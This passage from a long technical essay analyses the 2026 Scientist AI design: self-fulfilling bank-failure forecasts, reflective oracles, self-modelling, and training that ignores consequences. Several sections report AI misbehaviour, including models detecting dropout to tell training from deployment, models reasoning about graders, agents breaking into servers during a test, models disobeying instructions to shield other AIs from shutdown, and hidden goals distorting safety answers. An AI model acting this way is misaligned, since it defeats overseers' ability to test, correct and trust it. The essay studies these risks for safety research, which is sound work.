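That good result depends on the baseline, which is the probability that the bank would fail without a forecast. In the smoothed version of the bank example, the probability of failure rises in a straight line as the forecast goes from 0.4 to 0.6, with a tipping point near 0.444. With a baseline of 0.44, the interval is 0.30 to 0.44. With a baseline of 0.45, the interval is 0.45 to 0.95, and publishing it starts a run if depositors react to its midpoint. An error of one percentage point in the baseline can therefore decide whether the bank survives. Choosing the less harmful single answer gives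 0.30 in both cases.

For public bank forecasts, openly preferring the less harmful answer therefore seems better, provided people agree on the harm and the predictor can estimate it well enough. Heitzig's rule is more attractive where people can't agree or nobody trusts the harm estimates.

A range can also leave out information the system has. The interval for the reversed bank is 0.20 to 0.95, which is nearly useless to a depositor. If the central bank reacts to the highest number, it would step in after this interval was published, and the probability of failure would be 0.30. The predictor can calculate this, but including it would change the announcement, and possibly the reaction.

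### Fitting ranges into the 2026 design

Heitzig presents the method as a possible criterion for Requirement 5.19. The predictor would estimate the effect of each hypothetical range, and the scaffold would search for the smallest consistent one. The rule is deterministic and its only setting is the kind of set allowed, so auditors could check it easily. The predictor would still produce single probabilities, so the usual scores could measure its accuracy, as long as no training signal passed back through the choice of range. But the 2026 scaffold releases either one number or "noprediction", so its designers would have to extend the definition of a released answer.

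The guardrail could also use a range for the probability of harm when choosing whether to release an answer, withhold it, or defer the decision. Using the top of the range would make the guardrail cautious when the evidence is unclear.

The greatest practical difficulty is that the oracle must know how people would react to announcements nobody has made. With whole percentages from 0 to 100, there are 101 possible single forecasts, 5,151 possible intervals and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible sets. If the interval theorem's conditions hold, the oracle needs to know only the baseline and how people would react to a short sequence of single numbers. But to check for overshoot, it must also know how they would react to ranges. Heitzig shows that rounding answers to a finite grid guarantees that the search ends and never makes the answer narrower than the exact one, but the oracle still has to know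 the reactions.

Outcomes show how people react only to the range that the oracle publishes, and Heitzig lists estimating their reactions to other ranges as an open question. The 2026 design has the same problem with single forecasts, but it can draw on records of how people have responded to published numbers. There are probably far fewer records of depositors hearing that a bank's chance of failure is "between 0.20 and 0.30", so the predictor would have to infer from other evidence whether they would notice the lower or the higher number.

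## Whether the system can stand outside the world it models

Every rule for choosing a forecast depends on how people would react to the forecast, so the predictor has to include its own announcements in its model of the world. This is hard to reconcile with the original idea of a scientist who observes the world without taking part in it. It also raises the question of whether any system can accurately model a world that contains it.

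A model could leave itself out in four ways, and accuracy puts different limits on each.

| What the model lacks | In the bank example | Can it still be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| A working copy of its own computation | It can't replay its own calculation step by step | Yes, if a rough account of itself is enough |
| Any variable for its own answers | It can't represent "the published forecast was 0.95" | Only where the answers affect nothing it predicts |
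| A link from an answer back to its causes | A forecast set to 0.95 is no evidence of bad loans | Yes, for questions about the effects of an answer |
| Knowledge that it is the system described | It knows that some AI publishes bank forecasts, but not that it is that AI | Usually |

### Why a predictor can't run a full copy of itself

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a system inside the world is smaller than the world. A model exact in every detail would have to include the system, and therefore the model itself, so it wouldn't fit inside the system.

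Many predictions don't require a complete model of the thing being predicted. Anyone can predict what a calculator will display without tracking its transistors. A program can even contain its own complete source code, using a standard technique called quining. But if the program runs that code to find out what it is about to answer, the copy runs a copy of its own, and so on, so the calculation never finishes.

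More computing power wouldn't solve every case. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, so every possible map is inaccurate, however much the mapmaker knows. The reversed bank example has the same structure, because the central bank steps in only after an alarming forecast.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, showed that random answers remove the contradiction. Programs can ask their "oracle", a mathematical device, whether a given program returns 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program consults the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. They proved that an oracle can follow these rules for every program that is sure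 to finish and return 0 or 1. If a program asks whether it is more likely to return 1 than 0 and then does the opposite of the answer, the oracle answers yes half the time.

For the reversed bank, suppose the central bank asks whether the probability of failure is above 0.5, and steps in if the answer is yes. If the oracle says yes with probability s, the bank fails with probability

0.30s + 0.95(1 − s).

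If the oracle always says yes, the bank fails with probability 0.30, so the answer is wrong. If it always says no, the bank fails with probability 0.95, so that answer is also wrong. But if it says yes with probability s of about 0.69, the bank fails with probability exactly 0.5, and the rules allow a random answer. Perdomo's method gave the same mixture for this bank.

The original bank has the opposite problem, because a yes there starts a run and more than one answer is right. An oracle that always says yes is right, since the bank then fails with probability 0.95. One that always says no is also right, and so is one that says yes about 31% of the time, which makes the probability of failure exactly 0.5. Fallenstein and colleagues proved a general version of this for games: for every Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, there is some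 reflective oracle under which the players follow it. The theory therefore guarantees that a consistent answer exists but doesn't determine which one, so whoever built the oracle would still be choosing whether the bank survives.

Nobody can build such an oracle exactly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) explains that some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the oracle's behaviour. But the theory assumes that all the players consult the same oracle, which the paper describes as hard to justify. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agents in this theory have unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs.

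### A model with no forecasts in it

A predictor could avoid these puzzles by having no variable for its own answers. This wouldn't make its predictions about Halley's comet less accurate, but it could do so for bank failures, because a prediction that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money.

Suppose 60% of banks like the one in the example get no public forecast, 30% get a mild one and 10% get an alarming one, regardless of their accounts. A model that leaves out the forecasts can only give every bank the overall failure rate, which is 0.305. This is correct on average but far too low for the banks with alarming forecasts, 95% of which fail. Leaving out the forecasts adds about 0.11 nats to the expected log loss per bank.

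The omission matters more as AI systems become more widely used. Whether a laboratory finishes a project this year depends partly on what AI systems tell its staff, and some of those systems may be earlier versions or rivals of the predictor. The predictor could include every system except itself, but then it couldn't explain events caused by its own forecasts. Those events could be important if many people read the forecasts.

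### How the 2026 design puts answers into its language

Bengio and colleagues therefore give the system's answers their own variables. This makes the language hard to define. If people can ask the system about anything, they can ask about its answers, then about its answers to those questions, and so on. Definition 3.2 deals with this by building the language in layers:

1. The bottom layer contains ordinary statements, such as "the bank fails within the year", and records that someone said something.
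2. The words "not" and "and" combine these statements into longer expressions.
3. For every pair of expressions x and y, the next layer adds statements about the answer released when someone asks how likely y is given x.
4. The last two steps repeat without end, and the full language contains every layer.

The basic variables can only be true or false, so the design stores each answer as a string of binary digits, with one statement per digit. With eight digits, 0.30 is approximately 01001101 and 0.95 is approximately 11110011. The first digit is 1 exactly when the forecast is at least 0.5, so this one variable determines whether there is a run on the bank. Another digit records whether the scaffold released "noprediction".

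Each statement about an answer refers only to lower layers, so no statement is defined in terms of itself. No layer can produce the formal statement "the answer to this question will be below 0.5", because that statement would have to contain itself. But an English sentence can refer to itself indirectly, since a sentence printed on page 40 could be about "the answer to the question on page 40". Whoever decides which English sentences belong in the bottom layer would have to exclude such sentences.

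The layers also don't remove the causal loop in the bank example. The bank's failure is in the bottom layer and the forecast is in the layer above, but the forecast can still cause the failure.

Definition 3.6 rules out a different loop, in which a version's answers help cause the data that trained it. Each answer variable is labeled with n, the number of observations its version trained on. In every causal model the design allows, the answers of version n can't be a direct or indirect cause of any of the first n observations. Suppose a version trained on a million records publishes an alarming forecast that sets off a bank run, and a newspaper's report of the run becomes record 1,000,001. The forecast may have caused that record, but not any of the million before it. The restriction is reasonable because a version can't publish anything before its training data exist.

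The ban lets the predictor treat its data as fixed while it considers different answers. Setting an answer with do(...) may change only beliefs about the future, and the candidate causal theories count as part of the past. The predictor can therefore consider a hundred bank forecasts without changing its view of how depositors behave in general.

People may still act on a forecast before it appears. If the bank raises capital in December because it expects a harsh forecast in January, the cause is that expectation. Setting the January forecast to 0.10 therefore shouldn't change the predictor's belief that the bank raised the capital.

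Requirement 3.11 creates a harder problem because at least one candidate theory must be exactly correct. The system's answers are among the variables, so a correct theory has to explain how the system produces them. In principle, this description could be fairly short, since the training code, the data and the random choices made during training would be enough to reproduce the network. The design also allows theories of any length. But the network couldn't run such a theory in full for every question about itself, so it would need a rougher account, such as "this version's forecasts are usually close to the truth".

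If all the candidate theories were approximate in this way, none would be exactly correct. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a Bayesian system may then give miscalibrated probabilities, identify the wrong causes, or keep shifting its beliefs forever. The do(...) questions reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the predictor must still estimate all the other answers the system will release.

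### Predictors that include their own behaviour

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. Its "embedded" agents use a single model to predict both what they will observe and what they will do, whereas a standard reinforcement learning agent treats its own decisions as separate from the world it predicts. An embedded agent is uncertain about itself in the same way as it is about everything else, and it learns about both from the same evidence.

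This lets the agent use its own behaviour as evidence about similar systems. Two AIs may behave alike because they come from the same base model, or because they independently arrived at the same solution to a problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An embedded agent playing against an identical copy expects the copy to make the same choice as itself, so it cooperates.

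In the newspaper and broadcaster example, an embedded forecaster that observed its own answer to be 0.95 would expect the broadcaster's identical copy to answer 0.95 too, so it would correctly predict a run even if nobody read its own forecast. The Scientist AI's do(...) question sets the answer from outside, so the answer is not evidence about the copy's answer. This method is also accurate, but it answers a different question.

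Their difference matters for safety because the embedded agents choose actions partly for what those actions reveal about other agents. This allows them to cooperate without communicating, which is useful in a negotiation but dangerous among copies of a system that is supposed to have no goals. The do(...) questions exclude this kind of evidence, but the Scientist AI's ordinary questions allow it, so the system's expected answers to them can still provide evidence about its rivals' answers.

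Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a prior favouring simple universes, an agent's behaviour is always informative about its surroundings, because a universe containing similar agents takes less code to describe. If the Scientist AI also uses a prior that favours short descriptions, it would probably predict that other AI systems resemble it, even with little evidence.

The agents' predictions converge on the truth if the possibilities they consider include the true universe, with the agents themselves in it. Game theorists call this condition a "grain of truth". Meulemans and colleagues satisfy it for a very wide class of universes by using reflective oracles, so their result describes an ideal that no real computer can reach. The result shows that a predictor can consistently include itself in its model, but not that a trained network would manage to.

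### Not recognising itself

A system can have detailed beliefs about an AI without knowing that it is that AI. *Predictions & Self-awareness*, a LessWrong post, compares this to an animal that mistakes its reflection for another animal. Similarly, a predictor's training data may describe the predictor without revealing that the description refers to it.

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a 2019 post, proposed building a system that would stay in this condition. Such a system might learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico runs an important AI project, without ever concluding that it is that project. To find a cure for cancer, its users would ask for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years. The author argued that a system that doesn't know it exists has no reason to deceive people or protect itself.

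A predictor can usually be accurate despite this kind of ignorance. It can work out that a published forecast of 0.95 would start a run on the bank, even if it doesn't know who will publish the forecast. Demski and Garrabrant mention that a system may need a "bridging hypothesis", which connects what it knows about itself from the inside to a particular object in the world. The predictor can answer all the do(...) questions about the bank without one.

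On a plain question about the bank, by contrast, a predictor that is unsure which forecast will appear may answer 0.625, which is far too low once published. If it recognised the forthcoming forecast as its own, it could avoid the error, but only by choosing between 0.30 and 0.95, and the designers want to remove that choice. Recognising its own forecasts would therefore make the predictor more accurate on these questions but also more dangerous.

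In the comments on the post, one critic agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but thought that nobody knew how to build one. A system that affects the world can often predict it better by taking its own effects into account. The critic expected two of the author's three examples, a large language model and a system modelled on the human neocortex, to develop models of themselves. The author conceded that the third, an idealised Bayesian predictor, wasn't obviously self-unaware either. The author later replaced the proposal with another post, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, and a note added to that post says the author is no longer excited about this direction.

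A predictor's ignorance of itself doesn't rule out self-fulfilling forecasts either. Maxwell made this point in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a follow-up to the Predict-O-Matic discussion that considers a predictor with only a vague "outside view" of itself. For example, the predictor might have learned from old records that a certain AI's bank forecasts tend to be gloomy and tend to come true. Asked about a new bank, it would expect another gloomy forecast and a run, so it would give a high probability of failure. If the scaffold published that forecast, the forecast would cause the run, even though the predictor never realised that it was the AI in the records.

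### What trained language models know about themselves

According to the self-unaware proposal, a system can learn that its decisions affect the world only if it has information about its own internal activity and knows what that activity leads to. The proposal was to block the system's access to information about its internal activity. Recent experiments suggest that this would be difficult, at least in language models.

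Binder, Chua and colleagues define introspection as access to facts about oneself that training data neither contain nor imply. They test it by asking models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey inserted patterns that represent particular concepts into Claude Opus 4.1's internal activity and asked whether it noticed. The model could sometimes identify the concept. Critics replied that inserting a concept also makes a model more likely to use related words, so a correct answer may not show that it noticed anything.

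In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using random disturbances with no meaning. They tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. In some trials they applied dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations (the numbers passed between a network's layers) to zero and scales up the rest. In others they added random noise to every activation.

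They first showed each model two sentences, disturbed its activations while it processed one of them, and asked which sentence had been disturbed. With a strong enough disturbance, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most were always right. The disturbance might simply have drawn the models towards one of the sentences whatever the question, so the researchers also asked easy questions about the sentences' subjects, such as which one was about animals. The models still answered over 95% of these correctly over a range of strengths at which they could locate the disturbance.

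Detecting a disturbance in a single sentence was harder. When there was no disturbance, each model reported one at most 12.6% of the time. At the highest levels tested, most models reported noise at least 95.9% of the time and dropout at least 66% of the time. The models still usually answered no when asked whether an English sentence was in French, so the disturbances weren't just making them say yes.

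Only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, became better at naming both kinds of disturbance as the strength increased. But Qwen3-32B was strongly biased toward the word "dropout", and at the highest noise level it correctly answered "noise" only 14.5% of the time. With the labels "masking" and "jitter" instead, it identified the noise 86.7% of the time. None of 50 pairs of unrelated labels produced the same pattern. Most of the other models could learn from a few labelled examples to tell the two disturbances apart.

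This matters because developers sometimes use dropout during training and switch it off afterwards. A model that could detect dropout could distinguish training from use without any clue in the text, and could behave differently in use. The experiment doesn't show that any model does this. The models tested weren't trained with either disturbance, according to their developers' documentation, and the researchers don't know how the models connect the disturbance to the word for it.

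The ability also appears early in training. Olmo's developers published versions of the model, one of the eight, from different stages of its training. It could already locate disturbances better than chance after the first stage, when it had only learned to predict text. Preventing self-knowledge would therefore take more than leaving out the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

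More capable models also pick up clues from their tasks. Fornasiere and colleagues quote Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which says that recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". In its September report on the next versions, Anthropic found that models showed awareness of a grader in most long coding tasks at the start of reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers during a security test in 2026 had been reasoning about how to satisfy the test's grader.

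These results come from language models, many of them trained to complete tasks. The Scientist AI is trained differently, so it might know less about itself, but this needs to be tested. LawZero's researchers, who carried out the noise experiments, say developers need to ensure that a model can't distinguish training from use before they can trust tests of its behaviour.

### Knowing about itself and having a stake

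Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the Scientist AI would have no situational awareness. A reader on LessWrong objected that a powerful system for generating hypotheses would probably generate some about itself. *a case for llms as self predictors* supports this objection with the argument that a system has to consider what other agents expect from it in order to predict them, which pushes it towards modelling itself.

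The reader also argued that errors in the system's world model could have the same effect as persistent goals, even without a hidden goal or a dishonest answer. Suppose the world model wrongly represents the system as always publishing alarming forecasts. The predictor would then give a high probability of failure to every bank whose depositors might panic. If the scaffold published those numbers, thousands of forecasts would all push toward bank failures, as they might if the system had that goal.

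Bengio and colleagues reply in the 2026 paper that predicting one's own effects is different from caring about them. They expect the predictor to forecast the consequences, including harmful ones, of its released answers, and they no longer need it to be ignorant of itself. A predictor may know that publishing 0.95 would ruin the bank, and that the published answer will be its own. That knowledge gives it no reason to prefer 0.95 unless training has also given it a preference about what happens to the bank.

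This answers the claim that self-knowledge leads to manipulation. It doesn't answer the argument about errors, because a predictor with no preferences can still be consistently wrong about itself. The do(...) questions help by specifying the forecast, so a mistaken belief that the forecast will be alarming no longer affects the answer. The scaffold would have to use these questions whenever publishing an answer could influence what the answer is about.

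Bengio and colleagues also consider a predictor that infers a malicious agent may be behind its training data. They argue that the posterior can describe such an agent without becoming one, just as it can describe a murderer. If the evidence for the agent were strong, the predictor's explanations should include it and its estimates of harm should rise, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. But the guardrail compares the estimated harm from releasing an answer with the estimated harm from withholding it. If the agent would do the same damage either way, both estimates would rise and the guardrail might not block anything.

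The same LessWrong reader gave the example of a system trained only to rate chess moves. If someone always plays the move it rates highest, the two together form a chess player, although the system itself has not changed. Bengio and colleagues accept that a scaffold can similarly make their predictor part of an agent. They claim only that the agent's goal would then be in code that people can read, and this depends on training not having already put a goal in the network.

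## Training that takes no account of consequences

A predictor that knows what effects its answers will have is harmless only if nothing has taught it to prefer some of those effects. Requirement 3.36 of the 2026 design is meant to ensure this. It forbids any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers, whether those effects are actual, predicted or desired. The ban covers the training objective, the rule for updating the network, and the choice of which saved version (or "checkpoint") to keep.

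### What the rule forbids

The table applies the rule to the bank forecaster.

| Practice | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Scoring published forecasts against what then happened to the banks | No |
| Rewarding answers that users liked | No |
| Penalising the network for forecasts that started a run | No |
| Simulating depositors' reactions and training the network towards forecasts that would come true | No |
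| Keeping the checkpoint with the smallest error on live forecasts | No |
| Keeping the checkpoint that best fits the fixed data set | Yes |
| Training the network to say how likely failure is if the scaffold publishes 0.95 | Yes |
| Having the scaffold withhold a forecast because of its predicted harm | Yes |

The ban on scoring published forecasts removes the reward that made 0.95 a better answer than 0.30, and the incentive that Oesterheld and colleagues found for reporting something other than an honest estimate. The ban on using predicted consequences removes the same incentives when the public is simulated. Fornasiere and colleagues add that the rule excludes model-based planning, in which a system optimises its anticipated future performance. Training may reward an answer only for its accuracy on the current question, given the available data.

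The rule also forbids training the predictor to want good outcomes. A network that had learned to prefer that banks stay open would have a reason to give reassuring forecasts regardless of the banks' accounts, and to underestimate harm when the guardrail queried it. LawZero accepts that the resulting predictor can estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle but doesn't care about the principle. Any preference for keeping banks open has to go in the scaffold, where people can read it.

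If a learned component decides which database to search, Bengio and colleagues want to judge it by how much it improves the fit to the training target, not by its effects on the world. The drawback of this approach is that the network can't learn from its live mistakes during the current training run. Records of what happened to the banks can only go into the data set for a later version.

### An objective in two parts

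Bengio said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the predictor is trained without reinforcement learning. Training uses ordinary gradient descent to minimise an objective, J(Q), which reaches its minimum of zero only when all the predictor's answers match the Bayesian posterior.

The posterior includes probabilities for future events, and the data set contains no future events to check them against. The network has to work them out from what it believes about the past. Bengio and colleagues suggest an objective with two parts:

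J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Q_past is the predictor's answers about the data, their causes and the mechanisms that explain them. Q_future is its answers about later events, including the effects of its own released answers. The first part of the objective compares Q_past with the data, and the second checks whether Q_future follows from Q_past.

The symbol sg is the stop-gradient, which in the earlier bank examples kept training from rewarding a forecast for its effect on depositors. Treutlein and Hudson define it in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* as an operator that leaves a value unchanged but sets its gradient to zero. No ordinary mathematical function does both, so it is an instruction to the training software. In this objective, it keeps errors about the future from changing beliefs about the past.

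Suppose 30% of the banks in the records failed after a mild forecast, and r is the network's belief about that rate. Suppose also that the second part of the objective simulates next year's banks using r and charges the network the logarithmic loss on its forecasts for them. The best available forecast is r itself, so the total loss is at least

[−0.3 ln r − 0.7 ln(1 − r)] + [−r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r)].

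The first bracket measures how badly r fits the records, and the second measures how unpredictable the simulated banks are. If gradients can flow through both, training lowers r from 0.30 to about 0.10. The loss on the records then rises from 0.61 to 0.76 nats, but the loss on the simulated future falls further, from 0.61 to 0.33. The network would underestimate the banks' risk because safe banks are easier to forecast. With the stop-gradient, only the first bracket can change r, so r stays at 0.30 and the forecasts settle there too.

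The stop-gradient blocks only this one path. A search for the training settings with the lowest total loss could still select settings that produce convenient beliefs about the past. The construction also relies on the design's assumption that future events follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. Bengio and colleagues offer it as a sufficient way to meet Requirement 3.36, but they haven't yet worked out whether it meets the stricter, formal version of that requirement.

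### Shuffling the future

In the formal version, Fornasiere and colleagues describe a goal-directed agent as one that breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. They say a classifier trained with the usual logarithmic loss has no goal, but one trained with double weight on one class has a preference. If errors about failing banks counted double, the prediction with the lowest expected loss for a bank with a 0.35 chance of failure would be 0.52, and publishing that would start a run.

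Definition 5.1 allows any reversible rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. For example, if no past fact or causal theory distinguishes two banks, North and South, one such rearrangement, σ, swaps their entire futures in every possible world, including the forecasts published about them. Another reverses a set of future coin tosses.

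Each predictor Q has a shuffled counterpart, σQ, which answers questions about North the way Q answers the same questions about South. In symbols, σQ(y | x) = Q(σy | σx). Definition 5.2 then applies the idea to three things:

- A predictor is consequence-invariant if Q = σQ for every allowed shuffle.
- An objective is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ), so that a predictor and its counterpart always get the same loss.
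- A training process is consequence-invariant if a step from one predictor to another is exactly as probable as the step between their counterparts.

Bengio and colleagues require this of the objective and the training process, but not of every predictor produced during training. A freshly initialised network might give North a 0.4 chance of failure and South 0.7 for no reason. The requirement allows such an error at the start, as long as training doesn't favour it over the opposite error. A predictor can also pass the test without being useful, since one that answers 0.5 to every question is perfectly invariant.

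The posterior passes, and the proof is short. By definition,

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and Dₙ) / P₀(σx and Dₙ).

The shuffle does not change the data, which are in the past, so σDₙ = Dₙ. The numerator is therefore the prior probability of the shuffled version of "y and x and Dₙ". Allowed shuffles never change prior probabilities, so the numerator equals P₀(y and x and Dₙ). By the same reasoning, the denominator equals P₀(x and Dₙ), so the ratio is Pₙ(y | x).

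An objective that rewards particular outcomes is not invariant. Suppose South's owners pay for the training and add a bonus whenever North fails. One predictor exaggerates the danger to North, and its shuffled counterpart exaggerates the danger to South by the same amount. They are equally inaccurate, but the first gets a better score because its forecasts cause North to fail. An invariant objective would give both the same score. Bengio and colleagues make the same argument about any two outcomes with equal prior probability.

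The argument is weaker against the reward that causes most of the problems in the bank example, which scores published forecasts by logarithmic loss. That reward favours a run on either bank because a run makes the outcome more predictable. It doesn't favour North's failure over South's, so exchanging the two banks leaves it unchanged. Some other shuffle might expose the bias towards runs, but Bengio and colleagues argue only that the formal condition excludes a "canonical class" of violations, and they leave its exact relation to the plain rule for later work. For now, the plain wording of Requirement 3.36 is the better protection against rewards that favour predictable outcomes.

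### Steering a random walk

Bengio and colleagues use a simple example to show what invariance prevents. A number starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The probability of a step to the right equals the probability the predictor announces, but is kept between 1/4 and 3/4. Announcing any probability within those limits makes it correct, so a predictor could steer the number anywhere without ever making a wrong forecast.

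The relevant shuffle exchanges left and right in everything that happens after release, including the announcements. If the prior treats the two directions alike, an invariant predictor must satisfy

Q(right | number is at z) = 1 − Q(right | number is at −z).

Any push to the right at −3 needs an equal push to the left at +3. The table applies this to four ways of announcing probabilities.

| What the announcements do | Announced chance of a step right at −3 | At +3 | Invariant? |
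|---|---|---|---|
| Steer towards +5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | no |
| Steer towards 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | yes |
| Steer away from 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | yes |
| Don't steer | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |

Steering to an off-centre target such as +5 breaks the symmetry because it needs a push to the right on both sides of 0. Steering to the centre doesn't break it, as Bengio and colleagues note, and this exception is large. With the strongest permitted push, the number spends about 78% of its time within one step of 0, whereas an unsteered number would on average be about 25 steps away after 1,000 steps. The number was at 0 when the predictor was released, so an invariant predictor of this kind could, for example, hold an exchange rate near its level on release day.

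The symmetry also permits steering away from 0. Over 1,000 steps, this would move the number about 500 steps in one direction, determined by chance. Both permitted kinds of steering also make the steps easier to predict, reducing the expected loss from 0.69 nats to 0.56 whenever the number is not 0. In this example too, the symmetry rules out a preference for one side but not for predictability.

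A second version of the example puts the positions on a circle and rotates the number by a random amount just after release. This makes all positions equivalent, so an invariant predictor has to announce the same probability at all of them. The predictor could still keep pushing the number around the circle, but it couldn't steer the number to a chosen point. The protection is stronger than in the first version because this world has more symmetries.

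### Limits of the formal version

The choice of prior determines which shuffles count. In the random walk, exchanging left and right is allowed only because the prior makes announcements in both directions equally probable. If the prior had assigned probability 1 to the announcements steering the number to +5, the posterior would have predicted +5 and still counted as invariant. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior in this way. They also allow exchanging two self-consistent answers, such as the bank's 0.30 and 0.95, only where the prior makes both equally probable.

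Real events also rarely have an exact counterpart. North and South would have different managers and be in different cities, and if any plausible theory makes one of those differences matter, exchanging the banks no longer preserves the prior. A shuffle also can't simply exchange failure with survival for a bank that fails with probability 0.20, because the two outcomes aren't equally likely. Shuffles of pure chance, such as reversed coin tosses, always exist, but they may turn "the bank fails" into an event too convoluted to put to the predictor as a question. The protection depends on how many shuffled events the predictor's questions can express. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it.

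There is also no practical test for violations, because showing one requires finding a shuffle that moves the events in question, and watching the predictor's answers won't reveal such a shuffle. Bengio and colleagues hope instead to build an objective that has the property by design, partly by choosing training questions evenly. If training asked about North nine times as often as South, a mistake about North would add nine times as much to the loss, and a predictor and its counterpart would get different losses even though nobody had rewarded an outcome.

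Bengio and colleagues expect that balancing the questions this way would automatically satisfy the formal requirement. That seems plausible for the objective, but less so for the training process. Neural networks learn some statements more easily than others, and a simple statement's shuffled counterpart may be very hard to learn, so an ordinary network's updates are unlikely to treat the two exactly alike. Bengio and colleagues call the requirement strong and say they may eventually want to relax it.

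### Whether a goal could arise by accident

In the version of the 2026 paper that LawZero first published on 2 July, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes its predictions bring about. They changed this to "is given no stake" in the version of 14 July. The second wording is more accurate, because Requirement 3.36 governs what training rewards and can't guarantee what the network becomes.

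In the first stage of their training, current language models learn to predict a fixed body of text, and nothing rewards them for the effects of their answers. Yet Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this stage probably accounts for a good part of their hidden goals. His example was models that disobey instructions to protect other AI systems from being shut down. It is hard to see how this would help a model earn reward, but it makes sense if the model is imitating people, who protect others like themselves.

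Leaving out rewards for consequences isn't enough, because a model can also pick up goals by imitation. The Scientist AI is meant to avoid this because its predictor has to explain the writers instead of continuing their text. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the predictor has no goals at either end of training, since a random network isn't coherent enough to pursue anything and the posterior it is trained to approximate has no preferences. They worry that the network might acquire a goal in between, and no real network fully reaches the posterior.

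The safety bound in the 2026 paper addresses this middle stretch by limiting the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor to at most C_bad × R_shell. If randomly initialised networks are grouped by training loss, R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any group. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply that fraction. This term rests on consequence-invariance, because without a signal pointing towards dangerous networks, training could concentrate on them only by accident. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines if C_bad is assumed to be finite, but nobody can compute either number directly. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not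 an absolute guarantee. The argument is also meant for harms that take many coordinated errors, so the bound is more relevant to a plan to ruin a thousand banks than to the ruin of the one bank, which takes only one alarming forecast.

The argument for a tiny R_shell is that such coordination is rare. Bengio and colleagues describe a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical replies to each of them. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

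The errors would not be independent if the network had a hidden goal, because a single internal process that hides danger could cause all 10,000 of them. If one network in a billion contained such a process, at least one in a billion would be dangerous, which is a small fraction but far larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The disagreement is therefore over how easily a single mechanism can produce the whole pattern of errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a technical form of this worry, in which the harmful errors happen to lie in directions where the network can change a great deal without affecting its loss.

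They also reply that a goal has to show up as wrong answers, which the objective penalises. A hidden process whose answers always matched the posterior would do no more harm than the posterior itself. But the penalty can be very small. Suppose a network distorts its answers only about the effect of alarming bank forecasts, giving a 0.30 chance of failure instead of 0.95. If one training question in a million is about this effect, the distortion adds about 0.0000004 to the average squared error. A network whose average error is still 0.01 has more than 20,000 times as much ordinary error, which could easily hide the distortion.

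Requirement 5.17 is meant to help by guaranteeing questions about harm a share of the training. If that share were 1% and the network lied on all of those questions, the lie would add about 0.004, which is much easier to detect. This works only for harms the designers have listed, and only if the training questions resemble the ones the guardrail will use after release. A network that could tell the two sets of questions apart might answer honestly in training and lie later without penalty.

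Training might also favour goals indirectly. Hard predictions may require a network to plan its own reasoning, by choosing what to work out and what to ignore, and networks that plan well would have a lower loss. But planning a calculation is very different from having a goal for what happens to a bank. A network that answers well in training could also fail afterwards in many ways, most of which would produce nonsense rather than a scheme. This makes an accidental schemer less likely, but the networks that learn fastest might still tend to be the ones with goals.

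Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks, grouping those with about the same loss, and checking within each group whether features that influence training, such as gradient size, also predict signs of danger. If they do, training could be selecting for danger even though no one intended it. Researchers could also search each group for dangerous networks. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't confirm it, because the search might have missed them.

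The design also requires the predictor to explain its answers in ordinary language, giving reasons that contribute to the prediction. A hidden goal would then either appear in the explanations or make the probabilities inconsistent, which the objective penalises. Bengio and colleagues concede that this covers only what a network can put into words. They don't claim to have ruled out a process in the network's weights that might give coherent explanations and still distort the few answers that matter for safety.

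## When published answers return as training data

The ban on outcome signals applies to one training run, which uses a fixed data set. But developers will want to release new versions trained on newer records, and the old version's answers will have influenced some of those records. Suppose a published forecast from version one starts a run on a bank, and the bank fails. Newspapers report the failure, the reports go into the data set for version two, and version two learns that banks of this kind often fail.

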